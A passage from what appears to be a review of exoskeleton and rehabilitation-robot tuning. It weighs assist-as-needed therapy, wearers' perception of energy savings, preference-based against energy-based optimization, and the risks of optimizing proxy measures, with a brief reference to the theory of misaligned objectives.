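None of the differences in success was statistically significant. The robot group scored 2.8 points higher than the usual-care group on a 66-point scale of arm movement, but a change has to reach about 4 or 5 points to matter to patients. At three months, the robot group managed daily activities slightly less well than the group given extra therapy.

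The robot in the RATULS trial adjusted its assistance to each patient's needs. This was meant to prevent slacking, but it was not enough to improve arm function. Robot training also left out gripping and pinching, while in the extra therapy, patients worked towards tasks they had chosen. Effort may be necessary for recovery and still achieve little if patients put it into the wrong movements. Reinkensmeyer is less sure that the task matters so much, since simpler machine exercises have sometimes worked as well as exercises modelled on daily life.

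Two reviews describe a similar gap between moving the arm better and using it in daily life. *Robot‐Assisted Upper‐Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke* (2026) finds that robots can improve arm movement by the end of treatment, but rates the evidence on daily activities as very uncertain. *Robot-Assisted Therapy for Upper Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke* (2026) lists six meta-analyses of daily activities, three of which found a significant benefit. In one of those three, the benefit shrank from 0.32 standard deviations after treatment to 0.09 at follow-up.

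Trials that compare one kind of robotic help with another test the theory more directly. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (2026) found 13 of them, with only 369 participants in total. Four reported a clear difference. One favoured assistance as needed over constant assistance, and another favoured giving help when the patient tried to move rather than at random times. But a third found that continuous active assistance worked better than alternating it with no assistance. The clinical evidence for gradually reducing help therefore comes from very few patients, and is much weaker than the evidence from healthy people adapting to a push.

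### Therapy and daily assistance

Someone who wears a device to get to the shops may not be trying to recover. If an injury is permanent, or recovery has levelled off, saving effort may be what the wearer needs rather than a fault in the device. *The Outcomes of Robotic Rehabilitation Assisted Devices Following Spinal Cord Injury* describes 13 people who used less energy and walked further with the ReWalk, a powered exoskeleton for people with paralysis, than with unpowered leg braces.

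Energy use is also a useful check on such devices, because savings found in healthy walkers may not carry over to patients. *Mechanics and energetics of post-stroke walking aided by a powered ankle exoskeleton* (2019) tested six people who had had strokes. The exoskeleton increased the power of the weaker leg, but four of the six used more energy to cover the same distance. That is a poor result for daily assistance, though the device might have some value in therapy.

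Help can also let patients practise more. In the best-known trial of intensive arm therapy after stroke, patients trained for up to six hours a day, and Reinkensmeyer doubts that many people could keep that up. The same article describes Boost, an arm rest that let patients with severe weakness practise straightening the elbow while sitting in a wheelchair. With it, they did about 300 extra movements a day without direct supervision. If a device reduced the effort of each movement by 30 percent but the patient did twice as many, total effort would still rise by 40 percent.

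Saving effort during a session does not always prevent a training effect. In *Gait training using a robotic hip exoskeleton improves metabolic gait efficiency* (2019), older people used 4.2 percent less oxygen while a hip exoskeleton assisted them, and training with it still made their walking more efficient. The reduction was mild and the participants could already walk, so this is weak evidence about a robot that does most of the work for a patient with a recent stroke.

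Severely affected patients may be unable to practise without a lot of help. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* (2026) acknowledges that robots which guide a limb along a fixed path have the advantage of ensuring that these patients complete the movement. A sensible programme could start with such guidance and withdraw it as soon as the patient can contribute.

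The right objective therefore depends on whether the device should help people while they wear it or after they take it off. A therapy robot should give only as much help as the patient needs to manage safely, and its designers should judge it by how the patient moves without it. For a device used in daily life, designers can minimize the wearer's energy use within limits set by comfort and safety, and should judge the device by what the wearer can do with it on. The same exoskeleton could serve both purposes, with one setting for therapy and another for daily use.

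The hard case is a person who starts wearing an assistive device every day while recovery is still possible. The device might replace effort that would have helped them recover, or it might get them walking when they would otherwise stay in a chair. Regular tests with the device off would help show which was happening. If unassisted walking stopped improving, a therapist could reduce the help for part of each day and see whether progress resumed.

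## Whether wearers can feel an energy saving and choose it

People who agree that an everyday device should help its wearer can still disagree about whether it should minimize the wearer's energy use or follow the wearer's preference. If wearers could feel which settings saved energy and preferred them for that reason, both approaches would lead to much the same setting. The approaches may lead to different machines if wearers can't feel the savings or care more about something else.

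### How large a saving people notice

In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022) tested how well people can judge changes in their own energy use. Ten able-bodied adults walked in the Dephy ExoBoot, the powered ankle exoskeleton that Sefton's team later tested uphill. Every two minutes, the researchers randomly changed the size, start and duration of the torque. The walker then signalled with a thumbs up or thumbs down whether they were working harder than before, while a gas analyser measured their net metabolic rate. Most participants made about 100 comparisons over several days.

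The researchers varied three settings at once so that nobody could rely on a shortcut, such as assuming that stronger torque always made walking easier. They then fitted a curve to each person's answers:

probability of answering "harder" = 0.02 + 0.96 ÷ (1 + e^(−βx))

Here x is the change in metabolic rate, as a percentage of the rate in the previous trial, and β is the person's sensitivity. The curve runs from 2 to 98 percent to allow for an occasional careless answer, however large the change. When x is zero, the probability is 50 percent.

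The just noticeable difference is the change that a person judges correctly 75 percent of the time. Setting the probability to 0.75 and solving for x gives 1.155 ÷ β. The just noticeable difference averaged 22.7 percent across the ten people, which corresponds to a β of about 0.051.

Medrano and colleagues put the typical energy saving from the best exoskeletons at about 14 percent compared with wearing no device. For a change of that size, βx is 0.71 and the curve gives a probability of 0.66. The curve treats increases and decreases alike, so someone with the average threshold would correctly notice a 14 percent saving about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing.

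Thresholds ranged from 6.4 percent for the most sensitive person to 69.9 percent for the least sensitive. The table shows how often each would judge a change correctly, calculated with the same formula.

| Change in energy use | Most sensitive person | Average threshold | Least sensitive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| 14% | 91% | 66% | 56% |
| 23% | 97% | 75% | 59% |
| 39% | 98% | 86% | 65% |

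When the study appeared, the researchers knew of no device that saved enough energy for the average wearer to notice reliably. Later that year, Slade's team reported a saving of 23 percent at a fast treadmill pace, which just reaches the average threshold. Three of the ten participants in the earlier study had thresholds below 9.6 percent, the average saving from a decade of exoskeletons, so some people could probably feel the savings from earlier devices. The researchers found no link between sensitivity and fitness, but with ten people they could easily have missed one.

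The thresholds are rough estimates. Experts in perception recommend about 300 comparisons per person, three times as many as most participants made. The exoskeleton also couldn't change energy use enough to accurately measure the thresholds of the least sensitive people, which may be higher than estimated. Participants might have used other cues, such as the feel of the torque, which would make them seem better at sensing energy use than they are. Errors in the breath measurements would make them seem worse.

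Medrano and colleagues derived a lower threshold for cycling, about 10 percent, from earlier work. The cyclists could feel the pedals' resistance directly and were working much harder than the walkers. People may therefore notice an energy saving more easily when it comes with an obvious change in the force on their muscles.

Tuning a device is harder than noticing that it helps, because the algorithm compares one helpful setting with another. In Poggensee and Collins's experiment, customized assistance saved 39 percent of the energy used with zero torque, and generic assistance saved 31 percent. Customized assistance therefore used about 12 percent less energy than generic assistance, a difference that someone with the average threshold would judge correctly 64 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would need about 33 comparisons to have a 95 percent chance of getting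 most of them right. At two minutes per setting, choosing between two settings would take more than an hour of switching back and forth.

### Adapting to savings without noticing them

People can respond to much smaller savings without being aware of them. In the experiments by Selinger and colleagues, walkers changed their step frequency when this cut their net energy use by as little as 4 percent. Someone with the average threshold would judge a 4 percent change correctly only 55 percent of the time.

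The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different abilities. Medrano and colleagues asked people to compare their effort with what they remembered from the previous two minutes. People can change their step frequency without making that comparison, and the nervous system may use signals that never reach awareness. It can also make small corrections over hundreds of steps, so even a weak signal could eventually lead someone to walk more efficiently.

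Felt effort can also change when energy use does not. *The Impact of Cast Walker Design on Metabolic Costs of Walking* (2025) examined cast walkers, rigid boots that protect an injured foot or ankle. The designs affected how hard people felt they were working, as expected, but the expected effects on energy use did not appear. The study suggests that ratings of exertion combine strain in the muscles and joints with sensations from the heart and lungs. A wearer who says that a setting feels easier may therefore be right that their muscles are under less strain, even if the gas analyser shows no energy saving.

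Unconscious adaptation helps people make good use of a machine they are already wearing, but it doesn't help them choose that machine or tell an algorithm which of two settings is better. Designers therefore have a reason to measure energy use, because they can find savings that the wearer would miss. But a saving that nobody notices still has to benefit the wearer, for example by letting them walk further. The commercial device in Sefton's experiment saved 9.8 percent without making walks longer on average.

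### The price of walking uphill

Asking people to judge their exertion doesn't measure how much they value the help. *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance* (Medrano, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) measured this value by paying people to walk. Sixteen able-bodied adults who had never used the ExoBoot exoskeleton walked up a 10-degree slope on a treadmill. Every two minutes, they named the price at which they would walk for another two.

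The prices were bids in a second-price auction. The lowest bidder had to walk and was paid the second-lowest bid. The others rested without pay.

Under this rule it is best to bid honestly, because a bid affects whether someone wins but not how much they receive for winning. Suppose someone needs at least 75 cents to walk for two minutes, and the lowest rival bid is 90 cents. If they bid 75 cents, they win, receive 90 cents and come out 15 cents ahead. If they bid a dollar, they lose the auction and miss that gain. If they bid 50 cents and the lowest rival bid is 60 cents, they win but have to walk for 60 cents, which is 15 cents less than they need.

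Each session lasted about an hour, of which participants spent an average of 31 minutes walking. Their bids rose as they tired. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's bids and used the area under it to calculate the total price of the walking. A lower total with the exoskeleton meant the person found walking with it less unpleasant.

The table shows the changes in value as a percentage of the price of walking without the device, which averaged $58.50 an hour. The hourly amounts are based on that average.

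| Comparison | People | Change in value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance on, compared with off | 10 | +33.8% | +$19.80 |
| Wearing the device switched off, compared with no device | 10 | −31.8% | −$18.60 |
| Wearing the device with assistance, compared with no device | 16 | +5.8% | +$3.40 |

People valued the assistance, but it did little more than make up for the burden of wearing the device, and the remaining 5.8 percent gain was not distinguishable from zero. The evidence for the burden is also weaker than reported, because the published average and standard deviation give a borderline two-tailed p-value of about 0.05 rather than the paper's 0.03. The value of the assistance remains statistically significant when recalculated the same way.

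The average gain was small, but individual results varied widely. Nine of the 16 people gained more than the 9.4 percent that the researchers attributed to day-to-day variation, and four lost more than that. The nine gained an average of 27.8 percent, or about $16 an hour. The 9.4 percent figure came from repeated tests of only four people, so some of the 16 may be in the wrong group.

A price reflects everything the wearer notices, including the device's weight, noise, discomfort and novelty. Medrano and colleagues did not compare the prices with energy use, so nobody knows whether the nine people who gained also saved the most energy. The result supports the view that wearers care about more than energy, but it doesn't show how much of the price is due to energy.

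People put a clear value on the assistance even though they often can't notice a typical saving. This may be because fatigue builds up over half an hour of climbing, so a saving that is hard to notice after two minutes becomes easier to feel. They may also have valued the helpful push at the ankle, whatever it did to their energy use. In a separate experiment, people valued the device less on level ground, which fits both explanations.

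The participants believed they were bidding against people walking elsewhere, but their rivals were computer programs. This could have influenced how much participants asked for. It probably matters less for comparisons between conditions, because anyone who asked for too much in every condition would have raised the prices on both sides of the comparison.

### Choosing when a hip exoskeleton pushes

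The most direct test is to let people compare settings while researchers measure their energy use. Young, Foss and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, did this with a hip exoskeleton driven by compressed air. Ten able-bodied people walked for ten minutes in each of nine conditions, in random order. The device drove the thigh backwards (extension) in four conditions and forwards (flexion) in another four, and within each set of four, assistance started at different points in the stride. The ninth gave no assistance. During each condition after the first, participants nodded or shook their heads to show whether they preferred it to the previous one.

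The wearers' preferences had no detectable relationship with energy use, and Young and colleagues concluded that asking wearers is a poor way to find the most efficient timing. But the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship, because the published figures for each person show that energy use typically differed by only 5 or 6 percent between two timings of the same kind of assistance. According to the curve from the 2022 experiment, people trying to choose the more efficient timing would have been right only about six times in ten with a difference that small.

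There were also few such comparisons. Nine conditions give eight comparisons per person, or 80 in all. With the conditions in random order, only about 27 of these would be between two timings of the same kind. If people were right 60 percent of the time, they would choose the more efficient timing in about 16 of the 27, compared with 13 or 14 by guessing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

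Nine of the ten wearers preferred flexion assistance to extension assistance, although extension tended to save more energy. If people had no real preference, at least nine out of ten would agree on either kind only about 2 percent of the time. So people can feel the difference between the two, but they don't simply choose the more efficient one.

But the wearers' preference for flexion made little difference to their energy use. Averaged over all four timings of each kind of help, they used only about 1 percent less energy with extension than with flexion. The best extension timing saved 8.4 percent on average compared with the unpowered device, and the best flexion timing saved 6.1 percent.

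Wearers also tended to prefer assistance to none, and they usually used less energy with it. Preference and energy use therefore agreed in the comparison where the difference was most obvious. But the average saving across the eight powered conditions was only about 6 percent, so people were probably responding to how the assistance felt rather than to the energy it saved.

### Choosing the stiffness of a prosthetic foot

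The stiffness of a prosthetic ankle is how strongly it resists bending. In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* (2021), Clites, Shepherd and colleagues studied seven people with one leg amputated below the knee. Each wore a prosthetic foot with springy parts that store and return energy, and a small motor that changes the stiffness while the foot is in the air. At three walking speeds, the participants turned an unmarked dial until the foot felt right. On another day, the researchers measured how much energy each person used at their preferred stiffness and at 15 and 30 percent above and below it.

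Energy use did not change detectably with stiffness at any speed, so it could not explain what people chose. The researchers then checked which of 25 measures of how people walked were at their best near the preferred stiffness. Only one measure, the similarity between the movements of the prosthetic and natural ankles while each foot was on the ground, was at its best within 10 percent of that stiffness. The ankles moved most alike at about 7 percent below the preferred stiffness, which fell within the uncertainty range.

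People may therefore like a prosthesis that moves like their other ankle. They could also be seeking something else that also makes the ankles move alike, such as a smooth roll over the foot. The search was exploratory, and Clites and colleagues call for larger studies to confirm the result. In a separate test on ordinary ground, participants walked more slowly when the foot was softer than they preferred, so the preference may have practical consequences that energy measurements don't capture.

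Shepherd and Rouse (2020), in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, asked whether the specialists who fit artificial legs would choose the same stiffness as the people who wear them. Seven users walked up and down a 10-metre walkway while two to four prosthetists watched. After each trial, the user and the prosthetists recorded whether they wanted the foot stiffer or softer, without seeing one another's answers.

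The prosthetists preferred feet that were on average 26 percent stiffer than those the users preferred, and they were much less consistent. If a foot was 10 percent stiffer than a person's own ideal, a typical user would ask for a softer one about 96 percent of the time, and a typical prosthetist about 67 percent of the time. Neighbouring stiffness grades of one common commercial foot differ by about 11 percent, so users could usually tell when a foot was one grade too stiff for them.

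The users' consistency does not prove that they chose the best stiffness, because Shepherd and Rouse had no independent measure of it. The users also had more practice with the foot than the prosthetists did. Many of the prosthetists' comments described problems with feet that were too soft, such as the foot slapping the ground. These may be easier to see than the problems of a stiff foot, which the wearer can feel. When each user then discussed the choice with one prosthetist, the stiffness they agreed on was not consistently closer to either person's choice. One very consistent user moved towards the prosthetist's choice because they thought the prosthetist might know what was best in the long term.

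Measuring energy use probably would not settle such a disagreement, because the average gap of 26 percent is within the range over which Clites and colleagues found no detectable change in energy use. A better test would be to follow people for months with each stiffness and record their walking, pain and falls.

Prosthesis users also judged stiffness far more precisely than the exoskeleton wearers judged energy use. A typical user could tell whether a foot was stiffer or softer than their ideal when it was about 4 percent off, by the same standard of 75 percent accuracy. The tasks differed in that the prosthesis users compared each foot with an ideal in their minds rather than with the previous trial. But the contrast suggests that people can be very particular about how a machine moves while having only a vague sense of the energy it saves.

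### Settings that use almost the same energy

In a study by Schäfer and colleagues, eleven novices tuned four timings of a hip exoskeleton by feel. With the settings they chose, they used 16.6 percent less energy than when they wore the device with zero torque. Allowing for the device's weight, the researchers estimate a saving of about 13 percent compared with not wearing it.

The researchers then moved each timing earlier and later by 4 and 8 percent of the stride, one timing at a time. None of the four timings had a statistically significant effect on energy use. In 14 of the 16 altered conditions, the team concluded that the average saving differed from the original by less than 5 percentage points.

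Young and colleagues provide a way to check whether such a flat result is plausible. They fitted a parabola to average energy use at their four extension timings. The extra energy for starting the push too early or too late works out at roughly:

extra energy (percent) = 0.017 × (timing error)²

The timing error is the distance from the most efficient starting point, as a percentage of the stride. The added energy use grows with the square of this error, so errors of 4, 8 and 16 percent add about 0.3, 1.1 and 4.4 percent. The formula comes from only four points and another device, but it suggests that energy use should be about the same for all timings near the most efficient one. Neither the wearers nor a short breath test could reliably find the best timing.

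Preferences can vary widely without wasting much energy. Suppose two people use the least energy when the push starts at the same point in the stride, but one prefers it 6 percent of a stride earlier and the other 6 percent later. Their chosen settings would be 12 percent of a stride apart, yet each person would use only about 0.6 percent more energy than the minimum. Their choices would show no useful relationship with energy use, although both settings would be efficient.

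The flat curve also limits what the 16.6 percent saving shows about tuning. Schäfer and colleagues compared the preferred settings with zero torque, not with the settings everyone started from, which may have saved nearly as much energy. If so, tuning improved how the device felt but saved little extra energy. The researchers also suggest that people may have looked for settings that worked well even when the timing was slightly off, but if most of the curve is flat, people could have ended up on a flat part without looking for one.

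The average preferred timings were fairly close to those that other teams found by minimizing energy use. In Ding's experiment, the most efficient backward pull peaked 21.1 percent of the way through the stride on average, compared with a preferred peak at 20.0 percent. The preferred timings differed more from those found with Franks and colleagues' whole-leg machine, by up to 11.6 percent of the stride. But these experiments used different people and devices, so they can't show how much extra energy any one wearer used by following their preference.

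Preference-tuned assistance also saved energy in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, but only two or three people took part in those tests. None of these results compares a person's preferred setting with the most efficient one an algorithm could find for them.

### Where preference and energy use can conflict

Preference and energy use are more likely to conflict over how strongly a machine pushes than over small changes in timing. Schäfer and colleagues fixed the peak torque at 12 newton-metres, so wearers could not choose weaker help and lose some of the saving. In experiments by Franks and colleagues, an algorithm that minimized energy use kept raising the ankle torque to the limit the researchers had set for comfort. Wearers who controlled the torque themselves might have stopped at a lower torque.

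Comfort and saving energy conflicted strongly for the novice tested by Janwani and colleagues who was most comfortable with the device switched off. Some participants in Ingraham and colleagues' touchscreen experiment may also have given up a large energy saving by choosing weak ankle torque, but the researchers did not measure energy use.

Designers can therefore let wearers choose freely within a range of timings if an algorithm or earlier experiments show that energy use is nearly the same across it. For a setting that strongly affects energy use, such as peak torque, the designer should show the wearer how much energy their choice would save or add. Clites and colleagues similarly warn against applying their result to devices that greatly change energy use. The stiffness of their prosthetic foot made little difference to energy use, so users never had to choose between the stiffness they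 preferred and a large energy saving.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

To settle the question, researchers would tune the same device twice for each participant. An algorithm would search for the settings that use the least energy, and the wearer would search for the settings they prefer. Both would adjust the size and timing of the torque within the same limits, and each search would take the same amount of walking. Participants would need about two hours of practice first, since their preferences and most efficient settings both change as they learn.

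The researchers would then measure energy use with both tuned settings and let people choose between them without knowing which was which. The walks should last about half an hour, because a saving may become noticeable only as people tire. Participants should then use each setting for a few weeks and choose again.

The experiment would need about 14 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 5 percent in energy use between the two settings, if that difference varied between people with a standard deviation of 6 percent. Finding out why some people choose differently from others would take many more people.

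Some pairs of settings should also feel equally comfortable but differ in the wearer's energy use by known amounts, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. If people chose the more efficient setting more often as the difference grew, energy would be influencing their preference. Random choices even at a 40 percent difference would mean that it had no influence.

If wearers used almost as little energy at their preferred setting as at the most efficient one, designers could usually ask them which setting they prefer instead of measuring their energy use with a breathing mask. If wearers used much more energy at their preferred setting and still chose it after weeks of use, minimizing energy would mean overriding a lasting preference. If they liked that setting at first but switched to the efficient one after longer walks, designers would have good reason to distrust choices made in the first few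 minutes.

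## What goes wrong when a machine optimizes a proxy

Slade and colleagues argue that optimizing whichever measure is quickest to record may not benefit the wearer. They say the objective should be the outcome that matters, measured as directly as possible while the person uses the device. Human-in-the-loop optimization exists because nobody can predict well how a body will respond to a machine, and a designer who picks a substitute measure by intuition is relying on that kind of prediction again.

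Researchers accept a substitute measure after it passes a test. They first record the substitute and the real outcome side by side. They then run the optimization once with each measure and compare the real outcome at the two settings it selects. The second step is needed because the algorithm may end up at settings where the substitute matches the real outcome poorly, even if the two matched closely in the recordings. The energy estimate that Slade's team used outdoors went through this kind of comparison in the laboratory.

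### More power without an energy saving

Slade and colleagues' main example of a proxy is mechanical power. They warn that maximizing the power a device delivers does not minimize its wearer's energy use, even though more power would seem to reduce it. They cite the ankle experiment by Poggensee and Collins and another on running shoes.

In *Increasing ankle push-off work with a powered prosthesis*, Quesada, Caputo and Collins (2016) had six people with one leg amputated below the knee walk on a powered prosthetic foot. They varied how much work the foot did as it pushed off the ground, from the level of a passive prosthesis to twice that of a natural ankle, and kept the foot's other mechanics constant. The participants had six practice sessions before the measurements.

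Push-off work had no detectable effect on energy use, and nobody used less energy at the higher levels. Six people are too few to rule out a small average benefit. Still, an algorithm that maximized push-off would have raised it to the foot's limit without saving these people any energy. They generally preferred slightly more push-off than a natural ankle provides.

A larger experiment gives more support to ankle power as a proxy. In *Choosing appropriate prosthetic ankle work to reduce the metabolic cost*, Ingraham, Choi and colleagues (2018) tested ten people with below-knee amputations on a commercial powered ankle, the BiOM, at six power settings from 0 to 100 percent. Participants used less energy per distance walked at settings above 50 percent than at 0 or 25 percent, but the relationship between power and energy use varied considerably among them. Power may therefore be a reasonable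 guide to whether a foot is doing too little but a poor guide to the best setting for an individual wearer.

Malcolm, Quesada and colleagues found in *The influence of push-off timing in a robotic ankle-foot prosthesis* that energy use did not follow the predictions of simple walking models. When the prosthesis pushed off too early, people's thigh muscles worked harder and their steps varied more, which seems to have cancelled the energy saving.

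### A correlation that breaks at the extremes

A proxy can track the real outcome closely across ordinary settings and fail at unusual ones. Suppose a wearer's energy use, as a percentage of its level without assistance, depends on the device's power, p, in watts:

energy use = 100 − 2p + 0.05p²

Energy use is lowest at 20 watts of assistance, where it is 80 percent of its level at 0 watts, and it returns to 100 percent at 40 watts. A researcher who tests only 0, 5, 10 and 15 watts would miss this, because energy use at those settings is 100, 91, 85 and 81 percent. A straight line explains 97 percent of the variation in those results, so power would look like an excellent proxy for energy savings. An algorithm that maximizes power on a 40-watt device would lose the whole saving.

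The recordings do not reveal the problem because nobody tested the settings the algorithm would reach. More recordings between 0 and 15 watts would only make the researcher more confident in the proxy. To avoid this, the researcher can either test the extremes before trusting the proxy or limit the search to the range already tested.

### A benefit left out of the objective

A measure can also be accurate but cover only part of what the wearer wants. For example, an electrode on one muscle can miss extra work by others. Device weight is easier to overlook. Many experiments use motors beside the treadmill, so stronger torque adds no weight to the wearer, but a portable device would need heavier motors to produce it. Slade and colleagues suggest that the objective include the weight a portable version would have.

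Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person values several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. The model assumes that the person always benefits from more of each attribute and that resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. If the machine keeps optimizing, it pushes the omitted attributes down to their lowest possible values. The person's loss can be arbitrarily large if a low enough value of any one attribute outweighs everything gained on the others.

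Suppose 10 points are divided between energy saving and steadiness, and the wearer's overall benefit is the product of the two scores. The device starts with 2 points for energy saving and 8 for steadiness, and the algorithm counts only energy saving.

| Energy saving | Steadiness | Overall benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The wearer gains at first, so early results would encourage the designer to continue.

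The assumptions fit an exoskeleton only partly. A badly tuned device has not reached the point where improving one benefit reduces another. Long delays were both uncomfortable and inefficient for all three people Janwani and colleagues tested, so shortening the delay improved both comfort and efficiency. The algorithm also tries only perhaps twenty settings, within a narrow range of torques. In the example, a torque limit that stopped the search at 7 points of saving would leave the wearer with 21, less than the best possible but more than at the start.

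The theorem's unlimited loss therefore does not describe well what a torque-limited hip device will do. Its weaker lesson still applies, which is that whatever the objective omits is likely to suffer once the easy gains run out. The torque limit also has to be set at the right level, because at 9 points of saving the wearer would be worse off than before tuning, and a designer who never measured steadiness could not tell that 9 points was worse for the wearer than 7. Limiting torque doesn't directly limit every harm either, since a weak push at the wrong moment might make someone trip.

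Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies: letting the person revise the objective as results come in, and keeping the attributes it omits close to their starting values. The second resembles the limits that Choe and colleagues put on measures of how their patients walked.

### Luck mistaken for improvement

Even when a machine minimizes the right measure, choosing the best of many noisy readings overstates the benefit, and the error can be as large as a real saving. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each two-minute reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 percent. The lowest reading will be about 7.5 percent below the true value on average. With 100 settings, it will be about 10 percent below, so a longer search would seem to produce a better device even though the settings are all equally good.

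Now suppose the settings do differ, with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The setting with the lowest reading will appear to save 8.3 percent compared with the average setting, but its real advantage will be only 1.7 percent. A separate test of the winner, such as the five-minute walk in Ding's experiment, would correct the reported figure but would not find a better setting that had an unlucky reading. To find one, the researchers would need to retest the promising settings or use an algorithm that pools readings from similar settings.

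This is also the best argument for using a proxy. Suppose a measure has no random error but reflects only half of the real variation between settings. Choosing the best of 20 settings by that measure would give a real advantage of 2.6 percent, compared with 1.7 percent from the noisy reading of energy. Matching that with direct readings would require measuring every setting four times. So a proxy can beat direct measurement when the wearer has little time or stamina, provided that its relationship with the real outcome holds throughout the search. Slade and colleagues leave open how long each measurement should last.

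### A wearer and a machine with different aims

The wearer and the machine adapt to each other. Slade and colleagues warn that if their goals differ in certain ways and they adapt at similar speeds, the machine's settings can swing back and forth, run away, or settle at a point that is bad for the wearer.

Suppose a wearer is comfortable with a net push of 10 newton-metres at the ankle, but the designer has programmed the device to achieve 14. The device pushes with 14, and the wearer resists with 4 to keep the net push at 10. The device detects the shortfall and pushes with 18, so the wearer resists with 8. This continues until the device reaches its limit. If the limit is 30 newton-metres, the wearer ends up resisting with 20 to keep the net push at 10.

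Resisting the device takes effort, so an algorithm that measured energy use would tend to make the device push less hard, while one that measured only the net push, or the ankle angle it produced, would not. Most human-in-the-loop experiments also keep the settings fixed for a minute or more, which gives the wearer time to respond before the next change. Devices that adjust themselves at every step have less of this protection.

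Treadmill experiments have shown a milder version of the problem. According to Slade and colleagues, some treadmills quickly enforced an unusual relationship between walking speed and step frequency, and people responded by walking in strange but consistent ways.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) studied such interactions as games in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. People at a computer tried to minimize an on-screen cost that depended on both their actions and the machine's. The machine had a different cost. The two settled where game theory predicted, at a point that depended on how the machine learned. With one learning method, they reached the machine's optimum even though the person kept making the best response they could. Adapting skilfully therefore does not protect a wearer from a machine with the wrong objective.

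The same kind of learning can work in the person's favour. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, gave the machine no cost of its own and no access to the person's. It saw only what the person did. The cost in their experiments was:

cost = ½h² + ½m²

Here h is the person's action and m is the machine's, and the cost is lowest when both are zero. Suppose the machine starts at 0.6. While it stays there, the person's best choice is h = 0. In the next trial, the machine moves with the person, so that m = 0.6 + h. The person's best choice is now h = −0.3, which brings the machine to 0.3. The machine adopts 0.3 as its new starting point, and the next round brings it to 0.15. The machine finds the better direction by following the person's attempts to pull it that way.

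Across several versions of the game with 140 online participants, the machine consistently approached the person's optimum within ten rounds. An exoskeleton using this method might need neither a breathing mask nor a guess about what the wearer values. Slade and colleagues propose another method, in which researchers infer the wearer's priorities from the wearer's responses to different settings.

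But the participants used a computer mouse and could see the cost as the size of a circle. Each trial lasted only 10 or 25 seconds, depending on the version. Walkers cannot see their energy use and may take hours to learn a device. In Selinger and colleagues' experiments, most people did not look for a way to walk that used less energy until somebody made them try one. Isa and colleagues plan to compare their method with optimization based on breath measurements, which would be the right test.

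### Rewards written before anyone wears the device

Some designers now train the controller entirely in simulation. A computer model of a person walks in a model of the exoskeleton, and a learning program adjusts the controller to maximize the total reward. The reward is a formula that scores each moment of walking. Since no wearer is involved in training, anything the formula omits can go unnoticed until a person first walks in the exoskeleton.

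Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, trained a hip controller this way in about eight hours. Their formula rewards low muscle effort, smooth commands and low energy use by the device. It also rewards keeping the joints and pelvis close to recorded movements, and keeping the pressure under the feet near the centre of the supporting foot. The recordings were of one person walking, running and climbing stairs for 10 seconds each.

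The team wanted to reduce metabolic rate but chose muscle activation as a proxy. A model of energy use would have needed calibration for hundreds of muscles, and its output changes abruptly, which makes learning harder. The earlier paper *Simulating ideal assistive devices to reduce the metabolic cost of walking* made the same substitution and acknowledges that minimizing energy use directly might change which device comes out best.

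The proxy worked well on real people. Eight people used 24.3 percent less energy walking with the exoskeleton than without it, though it was not tuned to them individually. The savings were 13.1 percent for running and 15.4 percent for climbing stairs, also with eight people each. All the participants were able-bodied, and Luo and colleagues say the controller is not directly suitable for people with impaired walking. They suggest rewriting the reward for them, for example to include joint load.

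Later controllers combine different reward terms, which Liu and colleagues group into those for completing the movement, reducing the wearer's physical burden, and maintaining stability, safety and comfort. In practice, comfort usually means smooth or limited torque, which is itself a proxy. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) first trains the simulated person to copy healthy walking. It then adds the exoskeleton, requires less exact copying, and penalizes energy use more heavily. This gives a simulated person with weak muscles some freedom to walk differently.

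Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control*, put a model of energy use into the reward itself and tested what happens when device power is rewarded as well. The two terms were:

energy score = 1 − hip-muscle energy use ÷ 150

power score = 0.005 × (helpful power − 5 × resisting power)

All the quantities are in watts. Helpful power acts in the direction the hip is moving, and resisting power acts against it. Twenty watts of helpful power adds 0.1 points, the same as a 15-watt reduction in the energy used by the hip muscles. The formula therefore rewards helpful power whether or not the wearer saves energy. Smaller terms discourage abrupt or large commands and give the exoskeleton a small share of the simulated walker's reward for steady walking and low muscle activation.

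In simulation, the controller trained with both scores reduced muscle energy use by 8.8 percent compared with no device. Without the power score, the reduction was 13.8 percent, although the device's helpful power was slightly lower. This fits the warning from Slade and colleagues, but the comparison used one simulated body and the same energy model that supplied the reward. The team made the second controller by training the first one further. They report that further training without changing the reward brought no improvement, so the extra training probably does not explain the difference.

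In the simulation, a reward for low average activation in the muscles that lift the thigh would also have discouraged a pattern that saved energy. Average activation in these muscles rose, while their total energy use fell by 24 percent. This mismatch may come partly from averaging large and small muscles equally.

The team never tested the power-rewarded version on people. But the eight people who tried the energy-trained controller also tried an earlier one from the same laboratory, described in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026). The earlier controller's reward covered smoothness and whether the power helped or resisted the hip, and had no energy term.

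| Controller | Main terms in the reward | Energy saving in people while walking |
|---|---|---|
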